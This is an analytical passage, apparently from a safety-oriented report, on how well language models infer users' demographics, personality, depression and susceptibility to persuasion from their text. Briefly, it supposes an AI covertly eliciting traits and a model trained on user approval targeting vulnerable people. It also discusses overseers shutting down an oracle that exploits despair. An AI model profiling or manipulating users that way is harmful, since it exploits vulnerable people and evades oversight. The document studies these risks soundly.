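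They report results as a gain in macro F1, the F1 score averaged over the categories with equal weight, compared with always guessing the larger category. The average gain was .254 for gender, .248 for being from the United States and .242 for being under 25. These gains overstate how well the classifiers did, because the baseline is low. If the two groups are equal in size, always guessing one of them gives an F1 of .67 for that group and 0 for the other, so the macro F1 is .33. A coin toss scores .50, which is a gain of .17 with no information. On the same assumption, the classifiers' macro F1 for gender was about .59, which corresponds to being right roughly 59% of the time. This conversion is rough because the groups were not always equal.

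Even that may be an overestimate, because Agarwalla and Sayer concentrated on combinations of subreddit and attribute that had looked promising in earlier runs. They also do not say whether they kept each writer's comments entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. Without that separation, a classifier can do well by recognising a prolific writer's favourite subjects. Their study suggests that a simple classifier can usually find only a weak signal of age or gender in a single comment. It does not show how much a large language model could infer from the same comment, since a large model could also use the rare, specific clues that this method tends to obscure.

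More recent experiments often let the model decline to guess. *GraphProfiler* (2026) instructs it to answer "Unknown" when the texts do not support an inference, and not to rely on stereotypes. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025), which presents the text as a prompt that someone typed to ChatGPT, also allows an empty answer. A model that can decline may have high precision but low recall. If it names an occupation for 150 people out of 1,000 and is right about 135 of them, 90% of its guesses are correct (precision), but it has identified the occupations of only 13.5% of the group (recall). All these experiments also request the profile explicitly, and a system that can produce one on request may not use it when answering an ordinary question.

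### Predicting the age of chatbot users

Some companies already try to infer whether their users are minors. In January 2026 OpenAI began using a model to estimate whether the holder of a ChatGPT account is under 18, so that it can apply extra restrictions to teenagers. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age among the signals. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics of conversations. When the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI applies the restrictions, and adults can remove them by proving their age with a selfie or an identity document. Anthropic, whose chatbot Claude is for adults only, disables accounts that show "indicators of minor activity", but its page *Age assurance on Claude* does not specify what those are.

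Neither company gives an error rate on these pages. The best-known figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report, summarised in Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. If that means 12% of minors, its recall is 88%, but the figure doesn't cover adults restricted by mistake. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18 and the system wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would then flag 88 minors and 45 adults, so about a third of the people it restricted would be adults. TechRadar reported in *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* that some adults have complained about being put in the teenage version, but complaints don't measure how common the mistake is.

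Errors also occur in the other direction, with teenagers treated as adults. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American advocacy group Common Sense Media, published its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Over a week, its testers used accounts registered to adults to send 982 prompts that mentioned things like middle school, puberty and needing a parent's permission. Some prompts said outright that the user was 13. According to The Indian Express, in *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*, ChatGPT acknowledged the ages in its replies, but none of the accounts switched to the teenage version. OpenAI disputed the assessment, but the objection reported in Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* concerns when the parental controls were tested.

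A week may be too short for a system that relies on patterns over time, and testers imitating teenagers are not a sample of real teenagers, so the result can't replace a proper error rate. It still shows that a chatbot can respond to a user's age in conversation while the separate system that classifies the account takes no action. OpenAI's system is also a poor guide to what an oracle could do, because several of its signals, such as an account's age and active hours, come from records an oracle would not have.

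### Why forum posts overstate what questions reveal

Researchers mostly study Reddit because its text is public. *Beyond PII* (2025) notes a lack of real-world datasets for this kind of inference. But people on forums tell stories about their lives, such as how they chose a career or why they left a town, because these details make a comment worth reading. Agarwalla and Sayer found that subreddits about money and basic income were among the most revealing, which they attributed to people describing their circumstances there. Someone who asks an answering system how basic income is taxed doesn't need to describe their circumstances.

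The choice of forums adds to the problem. Staab and colleagues kept comments from 381 subreddits that they expected to reveal personal attributes. Many are about a particular city, state or country, and others are for women, men or new mothers. The models did not see the subreddits' names, but people who post in a forum about Houston tend to write about the city.

The test also left out most of the possible facts. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 facts, but the labellers could record only 1,184 of them, or 28%. GPT-4's score of 85.5% therefore applies only to facts that a careful reader had already inferred, and writers who revealed nothing could not lower it. Nobody knows how often the model would have been right about the other 72%. Accuracy was higher when the selection was stricter, with GPT-4's first guess right 92.7% of the time on the 222 labels where two readers agreed.

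The results for gender, the attribute that researchers have tested most widely, suggest how much the kind of text matters.

| Text | Correct | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments, for writers whose sex a reader could infer | 98% | Staab and colleagues |
| 100 tweets by each writer | 90% | Staab and colleagues |
| Dating-profile essays | 86% | *Language Models Model Us* |
| Student essays on set topics | 80% | *Language Models Model Us* |
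| ChatGPT messages without explicit self-descriptions | 76% | Zaman and Garimella |

The models and the groups of writers differ from row to row, so the type of text can't explain the whole decline. But the gap at the bottom of the table is wider than the accuracy figures suggest. For the tweets and dating profiles, a guess without any text would have been right about half the time. Zaman and Garimella's users were mostly men, so such a guess would have been right more often, and months of messages improved on it by only about ten percentage points.

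Staab and colleagues simulated conversations in which one copy of GPT-4 steered the chat towards revealing personal details and another played users with made-up profiles. The first copy guessed location correctly 60% of the time, age 50% and sex 68%. They describe these figures as similar to the Reddit results, though the overall score was 59%, far below the 85.5% for Reddit. The simulated users had instructions not to reveal their details, which makes the task harder, and a language model playing a person may leave different clues from a real person.

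A bare question can contain a clue as good as the hook turn. "Can I get a refund on my Myki?" points strongly to Melbourne, where Myki is the public transport card, although this time the asker could be a visitor. "How do I turn a PDF into a Word file?" contains no comparable clue. A better model will recognise more transport cards, district names and school exams than GPT-4 did, so it will be more accurate on questions like the first. On questions like the second, it has to rely on the base rates for people who use such systems.

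## Inferring personality from writing and from chat logs

A single phrase can reveal which city a person lives in, but not how conscientious they are. The Big Five traits are matters of degree, and they show, if at all, in many small hints, such as what people worry about, whom they mention and how they respond to correction. A system has to combine those hints to estimate where a person falls on each trait's scale.

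### From words to a trait score

The oldest method counts words by category. A program keeps lists of related words, such as first-person pronouns or words for unpleasant feelings, and calculates the percentage of a text's words that are on each list. If a 200-word message uses "I", "me" and "my" a total of 12 times, its first-person share is 6%. Researchers check whether people with a higher share also score higher on a trait. In *Linguistic Styles* (1999), the psychologists James Pennebaker and Laura King tried this on student essays and other writing. They found that people's word habits were fairly steady from one text to another but only modestly related to their Big Five scores.

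A trained model replaces the hand-made lists with weights that a program chooses to best reproduce the questionnaire scores of people who have also supplied their writing. The model adds up weighted word counts, like the classifier in the previous section, but the result is a position on a trait scale instead of the log odds of belonging to a group. Park and colleagues did this with Facebook posts in 2015, and their estimates correlated with the questionnaires at between .26 and .41, with a mean of .37. A newer variant, called fine-tuning, starts from a language model that has already learned the general patterns of English and adjusts it on texts paired with questionnaire scores.

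With large language models, researchers no longer needed labelled texts. Peters and Matz took the last 200 Facebook posts of each of 1,000 adults and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the text from 1 to 5 on each trait. They gave the models 20 posts at a time and averaged the ratings over batches and over three runs. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's questionnaire scores at .31 on average and GPT-3.5's at .27, not far below the .37 from a model trained for the purpose. A single batch of 20 posts, about 340 words at the average length of 17 words per post, was enough to achieve much of that accuracy.

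### Reading a conversation and steering one

People write Facebook posts to tell their friends about themselves, but they question chatbots for other reasons. The experiment by Peters and colleagues is the best evidence on how much this difference matters, because it distinguishes between what a system can infer from people's messages and what it can get them to reveal.

In February 2024, the researchers had 566 Americans chat with a GPT-4 chatbot, with 15 messages from each side, and then fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire. They randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots. The first was told to work out the person's Big Five traits through natural conversation without letting them notice. The second was told to get to know the person as if meeting them for the first time. The third had only the standard instruction to be a helpful assistant. The researchers also told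 about half of the participants to hold a natural conversation and the rest to use the chatbot as they would normally use ChatGPT, which made six groups of roughly 90 to 100 people. Afterwards, GPT-4 read each transcript and rated the person on the five traits.

The mean correlation with the questionnaires was .443 for the chatbot that drew out personality, .218 for the one that got to know people and .117 for the plain assistant. The table gives the correlation for each trait, averaged over the two groups that used each chatbot.

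| Trait | Drew out personality | Got to know the person | Plain assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .41 | .24 | .11 |
| Conscientiousness | .35 | .15 | .03 |
| Extraversion | .54 | .19 | .09 |
| Agreeableness | .36 | .27 | .20 |
| Neuroticism | .55 | .24 | .16 |

The same model rated the transcripts from every group, so the differences between groups come from what the transcripts contained. Elicitation nearly quadrupled the average correlation. The instructions to the participants made no significant difference.

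An oracle that only answers what people ask is most like the plain assistant that people used as they liked. The mean correlation in that group was .109, and only agreeableness (.183) and neuroticism (.193) were significantly above zero, on a lenient, one-sided test. The evidence is a little stronger across both plain-assistant groups, where four of the ten correlations (five traits in each group) passed the test, compared with an average of 0.5 expected by chance. Ordinary requests therefore probably contain a faint signal of personality.

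Suppose that a system picks out the third of its questioners whom it rates as most neurotic. Without elicitation, the correlation for neuroticism was .193, so if scores are normally distributed, about 41% of the people it picks would belong to the most neurotic third, compared with 33% if it picked at random. When the chatbot drew out personality from people who were using it as they liked, the correlation was .640, which raises the figure to 62%. The 41% estimate is shaky, because the 95% confidence interval around .193 runs from just below zero to .387, which corresponds to anything from 33% to 50%. Elicitation helped less with agreeableness, raising the correlation in the same two groups only from .183 to .245.

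An oracle can communicate only through its answers, but it can end an answer with a question. "What have you tried so far?" is a normal thing to ask someone with a broken boiler or a failing marriage, and the reply may reveal a good deal about them. The participants did not seem to mind being drawn out. On a seven-point scale, they rated the chatbot that elicited personality as more natural than the plain assistant and about as pleasant. None of the six rating questions asked whether people had suspected an assessment, so nobody knows how many noticed. Unlike passive reading, elicitation leaves a visible trace, because the system's questions appear in its answers.

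The figure of .109 may underestimate what an assistant could infer in real use. Participants with the plain assistant had to think of something to ask it, and Peters and colleagues suggest that people with a genuine need would reveal more about their circumstances. The researchers also used simple instructions and an older model.

### Real ChatGPT histories

Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey of ETH Zurich have since studied people who did have a genuine need. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (2026), they collected the ChatGPT logs of 668 people, a total of 62,090 chats, or about 93 per person. The participants also took a standard personality test. The researchers then fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, to sort people into three levels on each trait.

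The classifiers did better than random guessing "in multiple cases", which implies that in others they did not. Accuracy ranged from 35.0% to 61.8% depending on the data, according to *AI poprawnie odgaduje osobowość na podstawie czatów. Może tobą manipulować* on the Polish news site Interia.

Cögendez and colleagues single out the result for extraversion, where accuracy improved by 44% relative to the baseline in chats about relationships and personal reflection. This is a much smaller gain than 44 percentage points. If the baseline was one in three, as it would be for random guesses among three equal groups, accuracy rose from 33% to 48%, and the classifier was still wrong more often than right. The baseline could have been higher if the groups were unequal. But the highest accuracy reported for any trait was 61.8%, so the baseline was at most about 43% and the gain at most 19 points.

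Accuracy over three levels can be only roughly compared with a correlation. If we again assume equal groups and normal scores, two measures that correlate at .47 will put a person in the same third about 48% of the time, and two that correlate at .06 will do so about 35% of the time. By this conversion, the best result for extraversion is about as good as GPT-4's when it drew people out, even though nobody was steering the conversation, and the lowest accuracy in the study is close to worthless. The best result shouldn't be treated as typical, though, because it was selected from many combinations of five traits and many topics, and the highest of many noisy results usually owes something to luck.

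News reports disagree about which traits were easiest to infer. Desmarais's *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Euronews) lists agreeableness and emotional stability as the easiest and conscientiousness as the hardest, as does Interia. *¿La inteligencia artificial puede deducir la personalidad de los usuarios* (2026), from the Argentine site Infobae, lists extraversion and neuroticism as the easiest. Emotional stability is the opposite of neuroticism, so the disagreement is over whether agreeableness or extraversion was easier to infer.

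Both versions could be right if one ranks traits by accuracy and the other by improvement over a baseline. Suppose that 55% of people fell into the middle group for agreeableness. A program that always answered "medium" would be right 55% of the time, so a classifier that reached 60% would improve on it by only 5 points. That classifier would still be more accurate than one that reached 48% on extraversion from a baseline of 33%, a gain of 15 points.

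The subject of a chat affected what it revealed. Zufferey told Infobae that people who discuss relationships reveal more about their extraversion, and that conversations about religion reveal more about conscientiousness because they tend to raise moral dilemmas that show how seriously a person takes obligations. The explanation is plausible, but it is an interpretation after the fact. The researchers also ranked 20 kinds of personal information by how often people shared them. Work and education came first, relationships and family life fifth, and religion twelfth. Desmarais adds that the classifier did best with longer histories, which an oracle without memory would not have.

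### Interviews and prepared questions

Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, found that having people talk about themselves at length is not enough for a model to infer their personality well, which suggests that the main obstacle is not how little people say about themselves. They had recordings of 555 interviews with American adults, many of whom were adjusting to something difficult such as illness or stress at work. The interviewers followed a script about recent emotional and social experiences. After excluding people with incomplete questionnaires, the researchers gave 518 transcripts to three language models: GPT-4.1 Mini, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1.

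The highest correlation between a model's ratings and people's questionnaire scores was .25, for GPT-4.1 Mini on conscientiousness. No other trait got above .15. Llama's ratings of extraversion and neuroticism correlated slightly negatively with people's own. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering did not help.

The ratings were still very consistent. When the researchers ran a related model, GPT-4o Mini, three times on the same transcripts, its trait scores agreed at .81 or better, and perfectly for conscientiousness. Repeating a rating removes random variation in the model's answers, but it doesn't correct an error the model makes every time.

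They also varied how much text they gave GPT-4o Mini. With about 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which is longer than many questions people type to a chatbot, most correlations were below .06. Correlations were highest with 1,000 tokens, at .219 for agreeableness and .214 for conscientiousness, and using the full transcript did not raise them further.

The models did much worse here than GPT-4 did with the conversations it had steered, perhaps partly because of how the text was prepared. Zhu and colleagues put everything in lower case, took out the punctuation and trimmed repeated words and fillers, which removes some of a speaker's style. The models were also different, and one was a lightweight version. The purpose of the questions was probably the larger difference. People answering scripted questions about a hard month talk a lot about that month, and people of very different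 temperaments may describe a redundancy or a diagnosis in similar terms. A chatbot trying to place someone on five personality scales, by contrast, can ask about whatever it still needs to know.

Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, went further and wrote the questions in advance. Their chatbot, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, held 20 short conversations with each participant, four for each trait. To learn about conscientiousness, for example, it asked about something important the person had needed to get done that week and how it had gone. They preferred to ask what people had done rather than what they would do, since people tend to idealise themselves when they predict their own behaviour. A separate model then read all 20 conversations and scored the person.

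The correlations ran from .38 for agreeableness to .58 for extraversion and averaged .46, almost the same as in the 2024 experiment. But with only 33 participants, the estimates for individual traits are imprecise. The 95% interval around .38, for example, runs from about .04 to .64. The study also reports that the two methods gave equivalent scores on three traits, on the grounds that the average scores did not differ significantly, but a test with 33 people can easily miss a real difference.

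Participants rated the chatbot's profile of them about 4 out of 5 for accuracy, the same as the questionnaire's. This is weak evidence that the profile was right, because people readily recognise themselves in descriptions that would fit almost anyone. But it suggests that a person who sees such a profile may believe it.

### The questionnaire as a yardstick

Every correlation so far compares a model's inferences with what people say about themselves. Matšenas and colleagues acknowledge that this makes validation "inherently circular", since nobody can observe a person's true personality. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* mentions the same limitation in similar research on open-ended writing and speech, where the researchers did not test the AI against the judgment of friends or family.

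Peters and Matz could compare GPT-4's ratings with friends' ratings for 68 of their Facebook users, whose friends had filled in a ten-item questionnaire about them. The friends' ratings correlated at .304 on average with the users' ratings of themselves and at .276 with GPT-4's, so GPT-4 agreed with the friends about as well as the users did. On conscientiousness, the models and the friends agreed with each other more than either agreed with the user. Posts may reflect how people come across to others more than how they see themselves, or the models and the friends may share a mistaken idea of what a conscientious person sounds like, but 68 people are too few to tell which.

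Questionnaires also contain random error, which lowers any correlation with them. The standard correction is

observed r = corrected r × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in questionnaire scores that isn't random error. Zhu and colleagues used a questionnaire with just two items for each trait. If its reliability was .6, their best result of .25 becomes .32 after correction. The 60-item questionnaire in the chatbot experiment was much longer, and if its reliability was .85, the plain assistant's .109 becomes .118. A noisy yardstick may have hidden some of the accuracy in the interview study. It can't account for the weak result from ordinary requests.

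Models often rate people too high or too low overall, an error that correlations don't reveal. A model trained on questionnaire scores has learned what the average score is, while one that simply rates a text applies its own standard for a 3 or a 4.

Some of the resulting errors are flattering. In the interview study, about 100 people had scores in the high range for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and the models put nearly 300 too many there. But when GPT-4 judged people from their Facebook posts, it rated them as less agreeable, less conscientious and more neurotic than they rated themselves. In the chatbot experiment, it rated people too low on every trait, by about 0.4 points out of 5 for openness and 1.6 for neuroticism. The direction of the error seems to depend on the model, the text and the instructions.

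Stereotypes are a further source of error. On the questionnaires that Peters and Matz used, women scored higher than men on agreeableness by about 0.15 standard deviations, calculated from the test statistics. In GPT-4's ratings of the same people, the gap was about 0.9. Women also scored clearly higher on neuroticism in the questionnaires, but GPT-4's ratings showed no significant difference. Women's posts may have been warmer in tone, or the model may have inferred the writer's gender and based its rating partly on that. The ratings correlated with questionnaire scores about equally well among women and among men, so the model could still rank people within each gender. But if a system relies on a guess about a questioner's gender, a wrong guess can also make its personality rating wrong.

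### Requests that say little about the self

Most conversations with ChatGPT are requests for practical advice, information or help with writing. Someone who asks "How do I convert cups to grams?" is probably cooking from an American recipe. But sociable and withdrawn people would word the question the same way, so it provides no evidence about how extraverted the person is.

Requests that do touch on a trait can point both ways. Someone who asks "How do I stop putting off my tax return?" might be disorganised in general, or might be an orderly person whom one lapse bothers a great deal. People ask for help with what they find hard, and a trait describes what they usually do. This may be why conscientiousness was the hardest trait to infer from the Zurich chat histories and from talk with the plain assistant, where its average correlation was .03. It was the easiest in the interviews, where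 people were recounting things that had happened to them instead of asking for help. (It was also the weakest trait for GPT-4 on Facebook posts, so this can't be the whole explanation.)

A chatbot may have written the text that someone pastes in, a problem that hardly existed when researchers worked on essays and Facebook posts. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* describes a comparison of self-descriptions from seven language models with those of 70 people, in which the models came across as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable. If somebody pastes in an email that a chatbot drafted and asks for a shorter version, a system could easily take the email's patient, polite tone as evidence of the person's own personality.

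Other requests reveal a lot about the person. "Should I go to my cousin's wedding if I won't know anyone there?" contains clues about how sociable and how worried the person is, though whoever typed it probably didn't mean to describe themselves. An oracle will have very little evidence about personality if it receives mostly questions like the one about cups and grams, and more if people consult it about their families, their health and their quarrels at work. With those questions, it may not need a Big Five score to detect that the person writing is anxious.

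## Detecting distress, inexperience and other vulnerabilities

A reader can tell without a personality test that someone who types "I can't stop shaking and I don't know who else to ask" is in distress. Distress is one kind of vulnerability, meaning a state, trait or gap in knowledge that makes a given attempt to influence someone more likely to succeed.

A system could find and use a person's vulnerability through text only if their writing revealed the state or trait and people with that state or trait were easier to influence. Depression researchers usually test the first condition and persuasion researchers usually test the second, but few seem to have tested both on the same people.

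| Kind of vulnerability | Examples | How it might show | Evidence that text reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing state | Distress, urgency, fatigue | The person mentions it, or writes at 3 a.m. | Good only when people state their distress; mostly assumed for urgency and fatigue |
| Lasting condition | Depression, loneliness | Subjects that recur, self-critical wording | Measured repeatedly; weak in chatbot conversations |
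| Gap in knowledge | No means of checking a legal or medical answer | Basic questions, misused terms | Wording reveals some ignorance; inability to check is mostly assumed |
| General susceptibility | Gullibility, a weakness for flattery | Unclear | A few studies, with poor results |

### Depression in social media posts

In 2018 Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues compared the Facebook posts of 683 people with their medical records, and trained a model to pick out those with a diagnosis of depression. Such models are usually scored by AUC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen person with the condition above a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing scores .5. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* gives the Facebook model's AUC as .72. *Social Impact of Psychological Research on Well-Being Shared in Social Media* reproduces a post in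 which the research group announced a figure of .69 and called Facebook statuses "a (rough) screening technology".

Other researchers extended the method to more conditions. In *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts*, researchers analysed about 20 million words that 999 patients had written on Facebook. Adding this language to demographic information improved predictions for 18 of 21 groups of diseases, including anxiety, depression and psychoses. *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images* reports that models could recognise people with schizophrenia-spectrum and mood disorders from their Facebook activity more than a year before they first went into hospital.

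Part of this success may come from recognising groups in which depression is more common. In *Head versus heart*, age and gender alone predicted depression scores with a correlation of .253, and adding Facebook language raised this to .321. By the formula for random pairs, that improves the chance of ranking two people correctly from 58% to 60%. Loneliness was harder to predict, with a correlation of .133 from age and gender alone and .204 with language added.

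Researchers have since moved towards conversation. *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025* (2025) describes three tasks set that year by eRisk, a series of competitions in the early detection of mental disorders. Teams had to rank sentences by their relevance to 21 symptoms of depression, detect depression as early as possible in a conversation, and chat with a person simulated by a language model to decide whether that person was depressed. Success at the third task would be weak evidence that a system could detect depression in real people, because a model told to act depressed may show symptoms more consistently than someone who is trying to hide them. The interviewer could also ask about symptoms directly, whereas most questions to an oracle arrive without such prompting.

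### Depression in ChatGPT histories

Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, studied ordinary use instead. They recruited 766 ChatGPT users in the United States, Britain and Canada, who donated 187,093 conversations and answered the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about symptoms of depression over the past two weeks. Of these users, 195 scored 10 or more, which indicates at least moderate symptoms but is not a diagnosis.

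On average, people with high scores used "I", "me" and similar words more often (31 times per 1,000 words, against 25) and used more absolute words such as "always" and "never". They also wrote more about mental health and loneliness, and more often at night. To see how much this reveals about an individual, suppose we pick a participant at random and then one of their conversations at random. Before we read it, the chance that the person has a high score is 25%. We can then use Bayes' rule to update that chance once we know one thing about the conversation.

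| What we learn about the conversation | Share of conversations, low scorers | Share, high scorers | Chance of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It took place between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 9.7% | 14.2% | 33% |
| It is about mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% | 39% |
| It mentions loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% | 48% |
| It contains sustained self-blame or hopelessness | 0.7% | 2.0% | 49% |

Even when a conversation is full of self-blame, the chance that the person has a high score is only about 50%, and 98% of the conversations of people with high scores contained no such self-blame. These figures also depend on a small language model, GPT-4o mini, which labelled the subject and tone of the conversations. Sehgal and colleagues did not validate its labels and treat them as exploratory.

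Using people's whole histories helped surprisingly little. The best classifier counted words by category, as in the older research on personality, and had an AUROC of .591. It found 48.7% of the people with high scores. Of the people it flagged, 34.1% had high scores (about 95 correct flags and 184 false ones), compared with 25% if people had been flagged at random. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the classifier is too weak for screening.

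The result is well below the AUC of about .7 for Facebook posts. One likely reason is that people mostly use ChatGPT for tasks unrelated to their mood. The researchers also used a different measure, a questionnaire about the past fortnight, which may not match a chat history that typically covers 13 active months. Analysing the same conversations with a large language model instead of word counts might give a better result.

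### What a reader of messages cannot see

A stronger model doesn't solve the problem if the messages lack the necessary information. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) studied 80 adolescents with a history of depression or of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, who donated their private Instagram messages and answered eight questionnaires about their experiences over the past month. The researchers then had ten language models predict the answers from a month of messages, including messages from friends.

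The models were best at predicting things that happen in messages. With the better of two search methods, their predictions correlated with the adolescents' answers at .38 for how often the adolescents communicated online about mental health, .31 for discrimination and .27 for bad experiences with peers. These estimates are rough because there were only 80 people, and the .38 could plausibly be anything from about .2 to .55. On the other five questionnaires, which covered topics such as support from friends, belonging and sleep, no correlation was above .06 and some were negative.

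When a friend had offered comfort, the models often inferred that the adolescent felt comforted, although they had evidence only of the offer. Similarly, a message sent at 2 a.m. is poor evidence of fatigue, because it shows that the sender is awake but not that they are sleeping badly.

Some predictions were less accurate than their average error suggested. When Ding and colleagues divided the scale for belonging into four equal bands, the models chose the right band between 24% and 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The models' scores were off by only about a quarter of the scale on average, but a model can achieve that by guessing near the middle for everyone, even if it can't tell who is lonely.

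### Signs of a crisis

People in a crisis sometimes describe it outright, so a system doesn't always have to infer a hidden condition. According to Platformer, estimates OpenAI published in October 2025 showed that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% expressed suicidal intent and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

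The shares of messages were smaller than the shares of users. Gizmodo reports that 0.05% of messages, or about nine million a week, contained explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is an average of seven or eight messages for each user who showed such signs, so a system that sees a whole week of a person's messages usually has more evidence than one that sees a single question.

Estimates of such rare events are very sensitive to false alarms. Suppose the true share of users in a suicidal crisis were 0.05%, and a detector found all of them but also flagged one in 1,000 other users by mistake. It would report 0.15%, and two-thirds of its cases would be false. Detectors are also likely to miss people, because many in a crisis never mention it to a chatbot. OpenAI's wording, which the Australian Psychological Society quotes, covers only conversations with "explicit indicators of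 potential suicidal planning or intent".

### Who pays for a false alarm

In the earlier base-rate example, a detector looked for a condition that affects 2% of people and flagged 16 who had it and 98 who did not, so only 14% of its flags were correct. In general, if p is the share of people who have the condition,

share of flags that are correct = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

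Sensitivity is another name for recall (80% in the example), and specificity is the share of unaffected people whom the detector does not flag (90%). The classifier for ChatGPT histories had a sensitivity of 49% and, by the arithmetic above, a specificity of about 68%. The next table applies the formula to both detectors.

| How common the condition is | Correct flags, detector in the example | Correct flags, ChatGPT classifier |
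|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 60% |
| 25% | 73% | 34% |
| 2% | 14% | 3% |
| 0.15% | 1.2% | 0.2% |

Whether a system should act on flags like these depends on how the good done by correct flags compares with the harm done by false ones. With 16 correct flags and 98 false ones, each correct flag must do about six times as much good as each false one does harm. Adding a kind sentence and a helpline number probably passes that test. Sending the police to someone's home may not, since a false alarm could frighten the person and teach them never to confide in a chatbot again.

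A manipulator doesn't care about harm to the 98 people flagged wrongly, who will probably ignore an appeal aimed at depressed people if it means nothing to them. The flags are still useful to the manipulator, because 14% of the people targeted have the condition, compared with 2% without the flags. A profile too inaccurate for a doctor could therefore be good enough for a fraudster with a million potential victims. It could also be good enough for a model that has learned to single out susceptible users because its developers trained it on user approval.

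An oracle in the original sense, by contrast, may have only a few readers, whose job includes watching it for signs of manipulation. If it tries to exploit despair that a reader doesn't feel, the reader may notice and shut it down, so a detector that is right 14% of the time would be of little use to it.

### Using the same signs to help

Detecting distress also lets a system respond well to it. If someone asks about the maximum dose of a medicine and mentions that nobody would miss them, a system that ignores the second part could give a dangerous answer. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that OpenAI worked with 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's responses to users in distress. *DS@GT at eRisk 2025* (2025) describes a chatbot of a kind intended to identify people who may need to see a clinician, and to aid professionals rather than replace them.

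A system can often help by responding to what a person has written, without diagnosing them. A sympathetic answer to a sad message is appropriate whether or not the writer has depression. This avoids most of the base-rate problem, because the system makes no claim about a hidden condition.

In health conversations, ChatGPT recommended seeing a professional about equally often to people with low and high depression scores (16.0% and 16.9%), even though those with high scores were more likely to seek support. Sehgal and colleagues point out that someone who returns with the same trouble month after month may seem unremarkable in any single message. They suggest that a chatbot could offer an optional summary of recurring themes, or mention sources of help when a user discloses much more than usual.

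But this requires a memory of past conversations. An oracle with the resets that Sarma and Hay list as a safeguard could not detect that a questioner has been getting worse over time.

### Is gullibility visible in writing?

The most direct test compares people's writing with whether someone then persuaded them. *Winning Arguments* (2016) did this with posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The researchers tried to predict from the original post whether the writer would change their mind.

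Human judges saw pairs of posts and tried to pick the one whose writer was open to persuasion. They were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The researchers also trained classifiers on 10,743 posts and tested them on another 1,529. The best classifiers did better than predictions based on post length, but the researchers acknowledge "overall low scores". Writers who used "I" were more likely to change their minds, while those who used "we" were less likely to. Words like "certain" and "nothing" were also associated with resistance to persuasion.

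Even this weak signal may reflect the opinion more than the person, because someone can be stubborn about taxes and open-minded about films. Forum members have also volunteered to hear counterarguments. The word "I" is ambiguous too, since Sehgal and colleagues found that people with symptoms of depression used it more in their messages.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding Susceptibility*, trained a model on the Twitter posts of people who had or had not shared false claims about COVID-19, then used it to score how susceptible each person was to such claims. When people read the tweets of two users and judged which of them seemed more susceptible, the model agreed with them 72.9% of the time. The judges did not know what the users believed, so this figure measures only agreement with human guesses, which can be poor, as they were in the ChangeMyView study.

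Attempts to predict who will fall for automated accounts on social media have also produced little. *How many bots are you following?* (2020) mentions an earlier model that failed to predict how susceptible users were, and *Predicting Bot Vulnerability from Posting Trajectories* (2026) still describes the subject as little studied. Some safety researchers avoid the problem by assigning vulnerabilities to simulated people. In *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025), a language model plays an "emotionally-sensitive" or "anxious" target, and its instructions specify what kinds of pressure work on such a person. Such a simulation can show how a persuader behaves once it has a profile, but not whether real people with that profile would give in, or whether their writing would reveal the vulnerability.

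A system might gain little even from knowing exactly how susceptible each person is to persuasion. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer factual and reasoning questions and then discuss some of them with an AI adviser that argued for a particular answer, often a false one. In three of the four experiments, participants also filled in a questionnaire measuring susceptibility to persuasion, and those who scored one standard deviation higher were only 3.9 percentage points more likely to give in to the adviser. Most of the difference came from need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy thinking hard. People with more of this tendency were more resistant.

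A score inferred from text would be even less useful. If it correlated with the questionnaire at .44, about as well as the best chatbot inferred personality, and helped predict persuasion only through that correlation, a difference of one standard deviation in the inferred score would correspond to about 1.7 points (0.44 × 3.9).

When the adviser flattered someone in its first message, the odds that it would persuade them were about 2.5 times as high, after the researchers controlled for how the person had opened the conversation. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. They also did not test whether some people respond to flattery more than others, and there seems to be no evidence that a person's writing reveals how susceptible they are to it.

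### Being unsure of the answer

Confidence mattered much more than the questionnaire. The adviser had an estimated 82% chance of talking people out of a correct answer if they had been 50% confident in it, and a 60% chance if they had been 90% confident. People with low confidence were about as easy to move towards a false answer as towards a true one.

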